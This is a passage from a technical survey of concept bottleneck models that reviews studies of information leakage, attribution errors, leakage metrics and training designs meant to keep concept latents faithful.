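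The two true labels raise accuracy from 50% to 75%, and Shapley's formula assigns each of them 0.125 of this 0.25 gain. A model that was always right would gain 0.5 in accuracy, so its two latents would receive 0.25 each on average. Half of the credit assigned to "x is positive" and "y is positive" would then come from z.

Adding a third, unlabelled latent did not solve the problem. Over repeated runs, this latent predicted z with an average AUC of 0.4 and a spread of 0.4, which Mahinpei and colleagues take to mean that it did not reliably align with the missing concept. That average is hard to interpret because an unlabelled latent can increase or decrease as z increases, so an AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1. Firmer evidence comes from the labelled latents, which still predicted z with an AUC of about 0.69 even though the model could have encoded z in the unlabelled latent.

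Labelling all three concepts didn't remove the leakage either. Each latent still predicted the other two concepts with an AUC of about 0.65. The learned heads also made x look more important than it is in the true rule. Mahinpei and colleagues found a similar distortion with concept whitening, a training method that removes correlations between latents.

A later experiment by Klein and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They gave each of three digits its own colour, without exception, and trained an encoder without labels. The encoder combined digit and colour in a single latent, and attribution gave that latent almost all the credit for the prediction. This was correct about the latent's importance, but a user who had named the latent "shape of the digit" would have believed that the model recognised digits by their shape. When the researchers added images that broke the link between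 digit and colour, the encoder captured other features and the head began to use them.

Extra information does not always change the ranking of concepts much, however. Espinosa Zarlenga trained a model on the bird photographs with 22 labelled concepts and 500 unlabelled latents. Training also rewarded correct answers when the true labels replaced all the concept predictions. Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five latents with the largest weights for each species with those of an independently trained CBM. On average 4.31 of the five were the same, against 4.45 for two independent CBMs that differed only in their random seed. Without the additional training the overlap was 2.01. This is good evidence that a model can use extra information and still rank its labelled concepts much as a non-leaky model does. It is weaker evidence about how much credit each concept gets, since two heads can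 share their top five latents and give them quite different weights. The independent CBM is also only a reference point, because nobody knows the right attribution for these photographs.

### Whether a latent responds to the right part of the image

Attribution can also go wrong between the input and the latent. Margeloiu and colleagues drew saliency maps for "leg colour" and "bill shape" as well as wing pattern, using photographs on which the models had predicted the concept correctly. The simplest of their three methods measures how much the score changes when a pixel changes slightly. Integrated gradients adds up such effects along a path from a baseline image to the photograph, and SmoothGrad averages them over noisy copies of the photograph. For leg colour, none of the three highlighted the leg, whether the models were trained jointly or independently.

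A bad attribution map may come from a fault in the latent or in the attribution method. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, avoided this ambiguity by changing the image and measuring the change in the concept's score. Their synthetic images have up to eight fixed places, each with a triangle or a square. The shapes are independent, so the other places don't help an encoder predict the shape in a given place.

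The first test searches for the change outside a concept's own region of the image that most alters the concept's score, which runs from 0 to 1. Every encoder in the main comparison labelled all the concepts correctly, yet the search moved the scores by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in encoders with seven layers. Neither penalising large weights nor training on deliberately altered images brought the figure below 0.6 without a loss of accuracy. Two existing leakage scores stayed low because they compare latents with labels and don't measure where in the image the information comes from.

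Another test covers part of the image. If a latent responds to the right place, covering that place should change its score and covering another concept's place should not. Raman and colleagues ran it on the shapes, on the bird photographs and on photographs of everyday scenes:

| Images | Model | Largest change from outside the region | Change from covering the right region | Change from covering another region |
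|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | CBM with seven layers | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Shapes | Concept embedding model | 0.724 | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Shapes | Probabilistic CBM | 0.635 | 0.384 | 0.329 |
| Birds | CBM with seven layers | not tested | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Everyday scenes | CBM with seven layers | not tested | 0.144 | 0.095 |

The tests give different results for the shapes. The plain CBM did as badly as possible in the search, but when the researchers just covered a shape, it responded mainly to the right one. The search therefore measures what a score can be made to respond to, which may differ from what normally determines it. Raman and colleagues recommend the two newer designs, which represent each concept by a vector, because the search moves their scores less. However, these designs do worse than the plain CBM on the covering test.

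The plain CBM also failed the covering test on the bird images. Hiding the body part that a concept describes had almost the same effect as hiding a different part. With the tail covered, the model still predicted the tail's colour, apparently from the body or head.

Raman and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why accuracy cannot reveal this. Suppose that other concepts provide s clues to the tail's colour. Each clue applies to at least a fraction β of the images and is wrong at most a fraction α of the time when it applies. If the clues occur independently, a predictor that never looks at the tail can have an error of at most

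α + (1 − β)^s

With five clues that each apply to half the images and are wrong 5% of the time, the bound is 0.05 + 0.5⁵, or about 8%.

More varied data should then help, and their remaining test supports this. The test measures the largest difference in score between images with the same concept label, which for a deterministic encoder is close to a direct check of minimality. This difference shrank as the training data included more combinations of concepts. With half of the available combinations, it was 0.06 for the eight-shape images and 0.14 for both sets of photographs.

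In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) tested how labels affect attribution, using pictures of three playing cards. The concepts were the individual cards, and the task was to name the poker hand. When the labels described each picture and the cards appeared in many combinations, 70% to 80% of the positive relevance for most concepts fell on the right card. In a network without concept training, the share was 30% to 40%, about chance level. In a third version, every hand of a given type contained the same three cards. For example, the two, three and four of hearts always appeared together, so the labels gave the encoder no way to learn which card was which. Concept accuracy was still 99.99%, but most of the maps highlighted the wrong cards.

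These results weaken the case for generalising from Margeloiu and colleagues' maps to all CBMs, since the bird labels also give every member of a species the same attributes. But better labels may not always be enough. Furby and colleagues repeated the test on chest x-rays with separate labels for each image. The maps for different concepts became distinct, but even for the best concept, less than 40% of the positive relevance fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined.

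Attribution can mislead even when we know exactly how a model computes its answer. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, built networks that multiply each pixel by a learned coefficient and add up the results, so the coefficients are the true weights behind the prediction. They tested these networks on synthetic images whose relevant pixels were known. One version classified the images accurately, but its coefficients picked out those pixels hardly better than chance. Versions with a part designed to handle spatial patterns did much better.

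### From toy data to larger models

The digit, three-number and shape experiments show that a latent can predict its concept perfectly and still mislead, but they cannot show how often this happens in large models or how large the attribution errors are. They use a few, mostly independent concepts and heads flexible enough to exploit faint traces of information. In a large model, the concepts are correlated, noise may hide such traces, and the head is often a simple weighted sum.

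The random-concept result, at least, holds beyond small digit networks. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) added concept layers to pretrained image networks, including a version of CLIP, which learned from captioned images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose towards that of the original network as they added random concepts. Meaningful concepts gave only marginally higher accuracy than the same number of random ones.

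They also show why this can happen with a head that only takes a weighted sum and converts it to probabilities. Suppose a network's activations a contain thousands of numbers but vary in only m independent directions. Then a = Uz, where z is a list of m numbers and U is a fixed matrix. The values of K random concepts are Pa = PUz, where P is a random matrix. If K is at least m, there are enough equations to solve for z. The head can therefore reconstruct the activations and make the same predictions as the original network, whatever the concepts are named. Real activations fit this assumption only roughly.

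To see what a trained head can hide, Schmalwasser and colleagues used synthetic images of objects with a known shape, colour and texture. They compared the trained head with a fixed rule that gives the right answer whenever the concepts are right. When the concept layer had learned from images that looked very different from the test images, it got 77% of the concepts right. The trained head still identified every object, but the fixed rule identified only 21%. When the concept labels came from Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from a text description, concept accuracy was 85%. The trained head was right almost every time, while the fixed rule was right 4% of the time, compared with about 3% for guessing.

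Schmalwasser and colleagues distinguish this failure from leakage, because a latent can misrepresent its concept without containing anything extra. Here, though, the trained head succeeded, so the latents held enough information to identify the objects, in a form that did not match the latents' names. The experiment on photographs shows that accuracy is not evidence of meaningful concepts, but it cannot measure how wrong the attributions are, because the comparison with a fixed rule requires true concept labels for the test images and CIFAR-100 has none.

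## Studies that measure how much unlabelled information a latent carries

In theory, the amount of unlabelled information in a latent Z is I(Z;X|C), where X is the input and C is the concept label. This is hard to estimate for a trained network and is only an upper limit on what a head can exploit, so researchers use narrower measures. Some test how well a latent predicts the other concepts or the answer, and others replace the latents with true labels and measure the change in the model's accuracy.

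### Predicting the other concepts

Mahinpei and colleagues had looked for leakage by checking whether one concept's latent predicts another, independent concept. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, turned this check into a score that also works when concepts are correlated. For every pair of concepts i and j, a small helper network learns to predict the true label of concept j from latent i, and its AUC is the entry A(i,j). A second network makes the same prediction from the true label of concept i, which gives B(i,j). With k concepts, the *oracle impurity score* is

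OIS = (2/k) × √( Σ [A(i,j) − B(i,j)]² )

The sum runs over all pairs, including i = j, and the factor 2/k keeps the score between 0 and 1. Subtracting B accounts for concepts that occur together. If black-winged birds tend to be large, a wing latent should predict size as well as the wing label does, but no better.

The *niche impurity score* of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues is meant to detect information spread over several latents. For each concept, they exclude the latents whose linear correlation with the label exceeds a threshold, then measure how well a network can predict the label from the rest. The score is the average AUC over all concepts and thresholds, and they interpret 0.5 as no impurity.

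To check both scores, they made latents by hand for five mildly correlated yes-or-no concepts. In the pure version, each latent was a random number between 0.95 and 1 for "yes" and between 0 and 0.05 for "no". In the impure version, they cut each range into 16 slices and used the slice to encode the other four labels, so any single latent revealed all five. The oracle score was 4.7% for the pure latents and 22.6% for the impure ones. The niche score was 66.3% for the pure latents and 72.4% for the impure ones. Four older measures from disentanglement research hardly changed between the two versions.

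Both scores detect this leak, but the oracle score greatly understates it. Since each impure latent determines every label, perfect helper networks would have given a score of about 75%. The measured 22.6% reflects how much a small network can learn from very narrow slices. The niche score's weakness is that it makes no comparison with the true labels. The pure latents scored 66.3% instead of 50% largely because the concepts are correlated. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) still uses both scores and takes a niche score of 0.5 to mean no impurity, though pure latents can't reach that level when concepts are correlated.

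Neither score directly measures information about anything outside the labelled set. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a concept bottleneck model (CBM) on images of simple shapes in which the background colour usually indicated the class. On images without this cue, the model still predicted the concepts well but did badly at the task, and both impurity scores were higher than for a model trained on clean images. The colour could affect the scores because the concepts determine the class, so a latent that encodes the class colour also carries information about other concepts. A background unrelated to every labelled concept would have left both scores unchanged. Both scores also stayed low when Raman and colleagues tested encoders that responded to the wrong part of the image.

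### Predicting the answer

Parisini and colleagues give an example in which the answer is "yes" if either of two concepts is present. In a hard CBM, the predictions for the first concept clustered near 0 and 1, with some uncertain cases near 0.5. In a soft CBM trained with very little weight on the concept loss, the distribution of these predictions looked more like the answer's than the concept's. The oracle score isn't designed to measure this resemblance, since it doesn't involve comparing a latent with the answer.

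Their *concepts-task leakage* score (CTL) does. For latent Zi, concept label Ci and answer Y, it is

CTL(i) = max( 0, [ I(Zi;Y) − I(Ci;Y) ] / H(Y) )

If the latent Zi determines its own label Ci, then I(Zi;Y) = I(Ci;Y) + I(Zi;Y|Ci), where Y is the answer. CTL is therefore the information about the answer that the latent carries beyond its label, as a share of the answer's entropy. If the latent predicts its concept badly, the concept information it has lost can cancel out this extra information, so CTL can be zero even when the latent leaks.

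The *interconcept leakage* score (ICL) compares latents with each other:

ICL(i,j) = max( 0, I(Zi;Zj) / √(H(Zi)H(Zj)) − I(Ci;Cj) / √(H(Ci)H(Cj)) )

A model's CTL score is the average over its latents, and its ICL score is the average over pairs of latents. Parisini and colleagues estimate the information terms from the distances between neighbouring data points, which avoids training helper networks. The bias in these estimates depends on the number of dimensions, so the subtraction isn't valid for designs such as concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector.

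Despite its name, ICL can be positive even when no latent carries information about another latent's concept. In the three-coin example, C1 is whether the wings are black, C2 whether the bird is large and U whether the background is forest. If Z1 = C1 + 0.2U and Z2 = C2 + 0.2U, ICL is 0.5 because both latents contain U, although neither carries information about the other's concept.

### Replacing the latents with true labels

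Two further measures need only accuracies. *Surplus accuracy* is the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy a head can reach from the true concept labels. Margeloiu et al. and Mahinpei et al. both relied on this kind of comparison. The second measure is the accuracy of a head trained on the true labels minus the model's accuracy after someone has corrected every concept. Parisini et al. use it to test their scores. The sum of the two measures is the accuracy the model loses under full correction.

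The coins show how much the measures can disagree. In each row below, the answer is whether the background is forest, the body latent is Z2 = C2, and the head is as flexible as needed. D is 1 if C2 and U differ.

| Wing latent Z1 | Oracle score | CTL | ICL | Surplus accuracy | Shortfall after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 + 0.2U | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 50 points | 0 |
| C1 + 0.2U, where U agrees with C1 in 90% of photographs | 0 | 0.23 | 0 | 10 points | 40 points |
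| C1 + 0.2C2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| C1 + 0.2D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 points | 0 |

In the last row, all three scores are zero, although the model is always right and the labels alone would only allow guessing. The scores measure latents one at a time or in pairs, and here the answer can only be read from both latents together. Surplus accuracy detects the leak but doesn't show which latent contains it. In the first row, the shortfall is zero even though correction halves the model's accuracy, because a head trained on the true labels would also do no better than guessing.

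Surplus accuracy fails when the true labels already determine the answer, since no model can then exceed them. Parisini and colleagues' paired models show that leakage can still be severe in this case. They chose pairs with almost the same accuracy on both concepts and task:

| Data | Model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Shortfall after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-number data | Soft, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
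| Three-number data | Raw scores, λ = 5 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
| Simple shapes (dSprites) | Raw scores, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| Simple shapes (dSprites) | Raw scores, λ = 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
| Rendered scenes (3dshapes) | Soft, λ = 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Rendered scenes (3dshapes) | Soft, λ = 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

Here λ is the weight of the concept loss in joint training. The two models in the last pair differ only in λ, and both predicted essentially every concept and every answer correctly. Correcting all the concepts did not lower the first model's accuracy, but it reduced the second's to about 33%. The corrections could hardly have changed any rounded prediction, so they removed the variation among scores that all meant "yes" or all meant "no". The second model's head depended on that variation, even though the labels alone would have been enough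 to predict the answers.

In all three pairs, CTL and ICL together identified the leakier model. The oracle score varied too much between repeated evaluations to tell the two models apart. Parisini and colleagues also computed the scores for hard CBMs, which they assume cannot leak. CTL and ICL were close to zero, while the oracle score was about as high as for some of the leaky models. This may be partly because the oracle score squares the differences, so it counts a latent as impure whether it predicts labels worse or better than it should. The niche score was also very high for hard CBMs, and across models it tended to fall as leakage rose.

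They then trained many soft and raw-score models and correlated each score with the shortfall. A value of 1 would mean that the two rise together in a perfect straight line:

| Data | CTL | ICL | Oracle score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three numbers, weakly dependent concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Three numbers, strongly dependent | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Simple shapes, weakly dependent | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
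| Simple shapes, strongly dependent | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Rendered scenes, weakly dependent | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Rendered scenes, strongly dependent | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Bird photographs | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL is the best supported of the three. Its correlation is statistically significant on all eight data sets and higher than the oracle score's on each. The oracle score did slightly better than ICL on three data sets, although Parisini and colleagues say that both of their scores outperform the oracle score throughout. CTL's advantage is largest on the real photographs, where it matters most. Even so, a correlation of 0.49 on the skin lesions leaves about three quarters of the variation in the shortfall unexplained.

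The shortfall is also an imperfect standard. Parisini and colleagues say that a large shortfall proves leakage but a small one does not rule it out, as the first row of coins shows.

When models pass raw scores to the head, the number chosen to represent "yes" may cause part of a large shortfall. The rendered-scene pair avoids this problem because both models use scores between 0 and 1.

### What makes a model leak

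Parisini and colleagues used CTL and ICL to test four possible causes of leakage, the first of which is weak concept supervision. Leakage fell as λ, the weight on the concept loss, rose, but it levelled off above zero. Beyond a λ of about 10, training often failed, and either task accuracy dropped or leakage rose again. Increasing the weight on the concept loss is therefore not enough to remove leakage from a soft model.

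How far leakage falls as λ rises depends on how much information a latent can carry. The labels in these experiments were yes or no, while the latents were either scores between 0 and 1 or unrestricted raw scores. With raw scores, the minimum leakage was higher and raising λ reduced leakage less. This agrees with Mahinpei and colleagues' finding that squeezing the scores to between 0 and 1 lowered surplus accuracy.

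When the concept set is incomplete, a model can improve its predictions by encoding unlabelled information in its latents. Parisini and colleagues removed concepts from five data sets, which lowered the accuracy achievable from the true concept labels from about 100% to between 66% and 84%. Leakage of unlabelled information increased in 14 of 15 comparisons.

The last cause is a head that is too simple. A weighted sum cannot represent a rule such as "exactly one of these two concepts is present", so joint training pushes the encoder to compute part of the rule and store the result in the latents. When Parisini and colleagues changed the tasks so that a weighted sum no longer fitted them, leakage rose in 7 of 9 comparisons, and strong concept supervision usually did not compensate. Designers often choose a weighted sum because the credit it assigns to each latent is easy to read, but if the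 task needs a more complicated rule, that choice makes the latents less trustworthy.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that small networks also had higher oracle scores, especially when the encoder was small. This is weaker evidence of leakage because concept accuracy fell too, and the oracle score rises when latents carry too little information as well as when they carry too much.

### Information that bypasses the latents

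A score computed from the labelled latents does not measure information that reaches the head by another route. The energy-based CBM, which learns how well an image, a set of concepts and an answer fit together, has such a route. Before any intervention, it predicts the answer from the same image encoding it uses to detect the concepts. Its concept predictions could match the labels perfectly, and score zero on CTL and ICL, while the answer depended on something else in the image.

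Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) tested both routes in *Measuring What Matters*. They generated pictures of two types of fictional robot, with a known rule linking body parts to type, and trained four kinds of concept-based model. Some learned from accurate labels for the body parts, and others from labels made by the image model CLIP or from concepts that a language model had proposed.

Correcting every concept raised the accuracy of a standard concept bottleneck model (CBM) from 77.6% to 85.7% when the labels were accurate but the list of concepts was slightly incomplete. With CLIP's labels, full correction lowered the accuracy of a *label-free* CBM, which needs no human annotation, from 71.9% to 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two types. The energy-based model's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 70.5% on the language model's concepts.

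Accuracy could fall like this because the corrections disagreed with the labels used in training. To rule that out, Skirzyński and colleagues overwrote each model's concepts with its own predictions, rounded to yes or no. This left every yes-or-no answer unchanged, yet accuracy on the automated concept sets fell by a similar amount. The models must have used information beyond those answers, but the test can't show whether it was in the unrounded scores or in a side channel. Rounding also discards the difference between a confident and a doubtful "yes", which may reflect how clearly the part is visible.

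*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) uses a *shuffled-label test*, which gives each training image the concept labels of another image chosen at random and then retrains the model. The shuffled labels keep their frequencies and correlations but carry no information about the image or the answer, so a model that relies on the labelled concepts should only be able to guess. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a hard concept bottleneck model (CBM) was right 1% of the time, the same rate as guessing. A label-free CBM was right 65.3% of the time with shuffled labels and 64.8% with its proper labels.

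This is strong evidence that the label-free model's accuracy does not indicate whether its concepts are meaningful. Schmalwasser and colleagues' explanation for random concepts probably applies here too. But the test used a retrained model, and Park had to switch off a filter that would otherwise have removed every shuffled concept. The test therefore shows how much information the concept layer can pass on, which may be more than the original model's latents pass on in practice.

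Park's other test compares the original model's accuracy when it uses its own concept predictions with its accuracy when it is given the reference labels instead. Replacing all the predictions with reference labels improved the hard CBM's accuracy and sharply reduced the label-free model's. On CIFAR-10, a similar set with ten classes, correcting just 50 of 143 concepts in random order already lowered the label-free model's accuracy from 86.7% to 77.8%, while the hard CBM's rose from 86.8% to 89.3%. The reference labels in these tests came from CLIP, so the corrections were only as accurate as CLIP.

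### When the labels are wrong

Every measure described so far assumes that some set of labels is correct. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed the ten data sets that appear most often in 123 papers on concept-based models, and found errors or uncertainty in the concept labels of six. The data set of bird photographs, which 72 of the papers use, also lacks labels for parts that are not visible.

Random labelling errors make a clean latent look leaky. Suppose again that a latent tracks the real wing colour while annotators misjudge it in 10% of photographs, and that the answer depends only on wing colour. The recorded label lacks 0.47 bits of information about the real colour, so the CTL is 0.47. Surplus accuracy is 10 points, because the latent allows perfect predictions and the labels allow 90%. With five independent concepts of this kind, the oracle score would be about 9%, nearly twice what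 Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measured for their pure latents. The shortfall after correction stays at zero, because the faulty labels lower both of the accuracies it compares by the same amount.

Machine-made labels can make leakage scores too low, because their errors often follow a pattern in the image. If a labelling model assigns "black wings" to every bird in a dark forest, a latent that reproduces these labels exactly will score zero on the oracle score, CTL and ICL, and correcting it with the same labels will change nothing. Its name will still be wrong, and an attribution to "black wings" will still include the forest. A low leakage score on machine-made labels therefore shows only that the latents match the labelling model's output.

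Human labels can fail in the same way. The usual bird labels describe the species instead of the individual photograph, and Parisini and colleagues found that a head trained on all of them identified the species essentially every time. Surplus accuracy therefore cannot be positive on these data, however much a model leaks. Because the labels follow the species, the oracle score will also rate a latent that encodes the species' usual wing colour as purer than one that encodes the wing colour visible in the photograph.

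## Training experiments that restrict what a latent can carry

Putting more weight on the concept loss lowers leakage in soft models, but only to a certain level. Between 2020 and 2022, several groups tried changing the latents themselves to leave less room for unlabelled information, or at least to keep it separate. Most of their tests are now of historical interest, but the designs are still in use and the reasons they partly failed still apply.

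### Removing correlations

In a standard image network, the activations for unrelated concepts often point in similar directions, so a direction that someone labels "airplane" may also respond to beds. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, tried to give each concept an axis of its own. Their module replaces one of the network's normalisation layers. Let z be the list of activations at that layer, μ their averages and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of activations varies together. The module computes

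z′ = Qᵀ W (z − μ)

The whitening matrix W satisfies WᵀW = Σ⁻¹, which gives every latent a variance of 1 and every pair of latents a correlation of zero. Whitened latents stay uncorrelated under any rotation, so Q can be any rotation. Training sets Q to maximize the average score of each concept's example images on that concept's axis. These examples can come from a separate dataset, so the images for the main task need no concept labels.

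Chen and colleagues added the module to four networks that classify scenes and trained each for one more pass through the data. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original. They also divided the similarity of activations for images of different concepts by the similarity for images of the same concept. This ratio was 0.94 in a standard network, 0.85 with a concept loss but no whitening, and 0.35 with whitening. Compared with directions found after training, the axes were also generally better at ranking images of their own concept above images of other concepts.

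These checks cannot detect unlabelled information, since an axis can rank airplanes above everything else and still vary with the background. When the module was at the network's second layer, the top images on the "airplane" axis showed white or grey objects against blue, and a blue bed ranked higher on that axis than on the "bed" axis. Chen and colleagues treat this as a useful view of what an early layer can represent, but it also means that "airplane" is the wrong name for the axis at that layer.

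Mahinpei and colleagues ran a stricter test on images of the digits 1 to 6, where the task was to say whether a digit is less than 4. They aligned one latent with "is 1" and another with "is 2", and left "is 3" without an axis. Most training runs failed to align both concepts well, so they examined a run that passed all of Chen and colleagues' checks. A small network trained on any single latent from that run could predict any of the three concepts with over 95% accuracy. The head's weights were also misleading, at 0.874 for "is 1" and 0.056 for "is 2", although the two concepts matter equally for the task.

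One reason is that each latent in an image network is a grid of values, one for each place in the image. Chen and colleagues' ranking check reduces the grid to a single number, while Mahinpei and colleagues' test network read all of it. In this small model, the head received only an average of each grid, so the 95% is an upper limit on what it could have used. Later layers of a deeper network would receive the full grid.

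The other part is that uncorrelated variables need not be independent. Correlation measures only how well a straight line describes the relation between two variables. Suppose latent A is −1 for small birds, 0 for medium ones and 1 for large ones, all equally common, and latent B = A² marks birds of unusual size. The average of A is zero, and so is the average of A × B, because the small and large birds cancel out. The correlation is therefore zero, but A completely determines B, and the two share 0.92 bits of information.

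Making the latents fully independent would not be enough either. In the three-coin example, Z1 = C1 + 0.2U and Z2 = C2 are already independent. Whitening only rescales them and the best rotation leaves them unchanged, so Z1 still carries information about the forest. Mahinpei and colleagues recommend minimising the mutual information between latents during training, but acknowledge that a latent could still encode several independent concepts.

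The module cannot remove information by itself. As long as no latent is an exact linear combination of the others, W and Q are both invertible, so anyone can recover z from z′. Whitening can also damage good latents when concepts occur together. If black wings and forests agree in 90% of photographs, perfect latents for the two labels have a correlation of 0.8, and forcing that correlation to zero mixes at least one of them with something else. Chen and colleagues raise the same concern about "airplane" and "sky", and suggest removing correlations only between groups of related concepts.

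### Passing on only yes or no

A hard concept restricts the values that a latent can take. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) accepted that this prevents leakage and asked why hard models are less accurate than soft ones. They attributed the gap to concept labels that omit relevant information and to an encoder that predicts each concept separately.

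The second cause matters when concepts constrain each other. Suppose every animal has either fur or scales, and an encoder gives each a probability of 50%. A hard model draws yes-or-no values from these probabilities, passes each draw to the head and averages the outputs. If it draws the two concepts separately, a quarter of the draws have both fur and scales and another quarter have neither, so half of the head's inputs are combinations that no animal has.

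The remedy is an *autoregressive* encoder, which predicts the concepts one at a time, each from the image and the values already drawn for earlier concepts. If it has drawn fur, for example, it is unlikely to draw scales. Interventions need an extra step, because correcting a late concept should also affect the earlier ones. The model holds the corrected values fixed, draws the others, and weights each draw by how probable the corrections are given the values before them. If a user sets "scales" to yes, draws that already contain fur get almost no weight.

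Havasi and colleagues tested this on the bird photographs and on hospital records, where the task is to compute a warning score from 22 concepts such as "severe fever". In both cases the true labels contain everything needed for the answer. Concept accuracy here is the share of examples with every concept right at once:

| Model | Hospital: concepts | Hospital: score | Birds: concepts | Birds: species |
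|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 38.7% | 48.0% | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The joint model with λ = 0.01 shows leakage most clearly, because it almost never predicts all of a bird's attributes correctly but still identifies the species 82% of the time. The autoregressive model cannot leak information this way, yet its accuracy is within a percentage point of the best soft model's. When the researchers corrected the models' concept predictions, the autoregressive model's accuracy rose, while that of the soft joint models quickly fell.

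Some of the gains on the birds have other explanations. The soft independent encoder and the hard encoder are both trained on the concept loss alone, so leakage cannot account for the 20-point gap between them. Longer training may explain it, since the hard model was trained for 150 passes through the data and the soft one for 60. The autoregressive model's two bird scores, 81.4% and 81.7%, are also suspiciously close. Because the bird labels follow the species, getting all 112 attributes right is nearly the same task as identifying the species. An encoder that uses its earlier predictions may infer the later ones from the species it has in effect recognised, without using visual evidence from the relevant body part.

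For labels that miss something, Havasi and colleagues add a *side channel* of unlabelled yes-or-no latents, 20 for the hospital records and 100 for the birds. A small extra network learns to guess these latents from the labelled concepts alone. A user who wants an answer based only on the labels can substitute the guesses for the real values. The same device lets them estimate a completeness score, where X is the input, C the labels and Y the answer:

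completeness = I(Y;C) / I(Y; C and X)

A completeness score of 1 means that the input gives no further information about the answer once the labels are known. For the coins, where the answer is the forest, completeness is 0 if wings and forest are independent and 0.53 if they agree in 90% of photographs.

The researchers then withheld groups of concepts during training. With the side channel on, the hard model matched the soft joint model's accuracy. With the guesses substituted, it did no better than a hard model without a side channel. The extra latents therefore carried roughly the information that a soft model would have leaked. In Mahinpei and colleagues' missing-concept experiment, by contrast, the labelled latents beside the spare latent were soft and could still leak. Researchers disagree about whether a side channel weakens the role of the labelled concepts. It also slows training.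 On the hospital records, one pass took 27 seconds for a plain hard model, 173 for the autoregressive one and 309 with the side channel added.

### Why many hard concepts can still carry too much

A hard concept is a single bit, but a long list of bits can pin down an input. Ten straight lines can cut a sheet of paper into up to 56 regions, and 100 lines into up to 5,051. Knowing which side of every line a point is on is enough to identify its region. Images of digits vary mainly in a few directions, so yes-or-no answers to arbitrary questions locate an image fairly well, and its neighbours usually show the same digit. This is why Mahinpei and colleagues could tell odd from even digits with 78% accuracy from 100 meaningless hard concepts. They drew every coefficient between 0 and 1, so each boundary mostly separated images with a lot of ink from images with little. More varied boundaries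 would probably have revealed more.

Meaningful labels combine in the same way, so the full list of bird attributes identifies a species. This complicates attribution, although it isn't leakage. A head may use "black wings" as part of the combination that identifies a species, and the credit assigned to "black wings" then depends as much on the other attributes in the list as on anything about wings.

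Hard concepts can leak in the strict sense through their errors. A rounded prediction that is wrong 3% of the time can carry up to 0.19 bits beyond its label. Over 112 concepts the limit is about 22 bits, and 7.6 bits are enough to identify one of 200 species. Real errors overlap, so the true amount is surely much smaller, but errors that follow a pattern, such as failing to detect black wings in dark forests, do carry information about the forest.

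Whether the head can use such patterns depends on how it is trained. In Havasi and colleagues' hard models, the head learns from the true labels, so it is never trained on the encoder's mistakes and cannot learn to decode them. This matters as much as the rounding. These models average the head's predictions over 200 draws, and the average does change when the probability of black wings rises from 0.93 to 0.97, but only in the way that a greater chance of black wings should change it. A head trained on the encoder's own hard predictions would lack this protection.

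### Keeping the doubt and dropping the rest

Rounding also throws away the difference between a clear case and a doubtful one. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried to keep that difference without the leak. They used *dropout*, which normally switches off random neurons only during training, and left it on at prediction time, so the encoder gives a slightly different score each time it processes the same image. Their method rounds each score to yes or no and averages the results. If 70 of 100 runs give "yes", the head receives 0.7.

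They compared this with ordinary soft scores, with soft scores averaged over the same kind of runs, and with plain rounding. Four of the data sets consist of clusters of points in a plane, and two come from a variant of Mahinpei and colleagues' digit test with 3 and 4 as the concepts. The head was a simple rule that copies the answer of the three most similar training examples. The table gives its accuracy on five of the sets:

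| Data | Soft | Soft, averaged | Hard | Hard, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters, label unrelated to answer | 85.6% | 83.7% | 49.5% | 49.7% |
| Digits without 3s and 4s | 67.3% | 64.9% | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| All digits | 64.2% | 62.7% | 59.6% | 59.8% |
| Clusters, concept slightly ambiguous for one answer | 99.5% | 99.8% | 48.6% | 59.5% |
| Clusters, concept undecidable for one answer | 99.7% | 99.3% | 51.9% | 95.2% |

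In the first three rows, averaging rounded predictions works as intended. With all digits present, the true labels allow 60% accuracy, because they determine the answer for 3s and 4s and leave the other eight digits to chance. Both hard versions score almost exactly 60%. Averaging unrounded scores does little, so the benefit comes from rounding before averaging.

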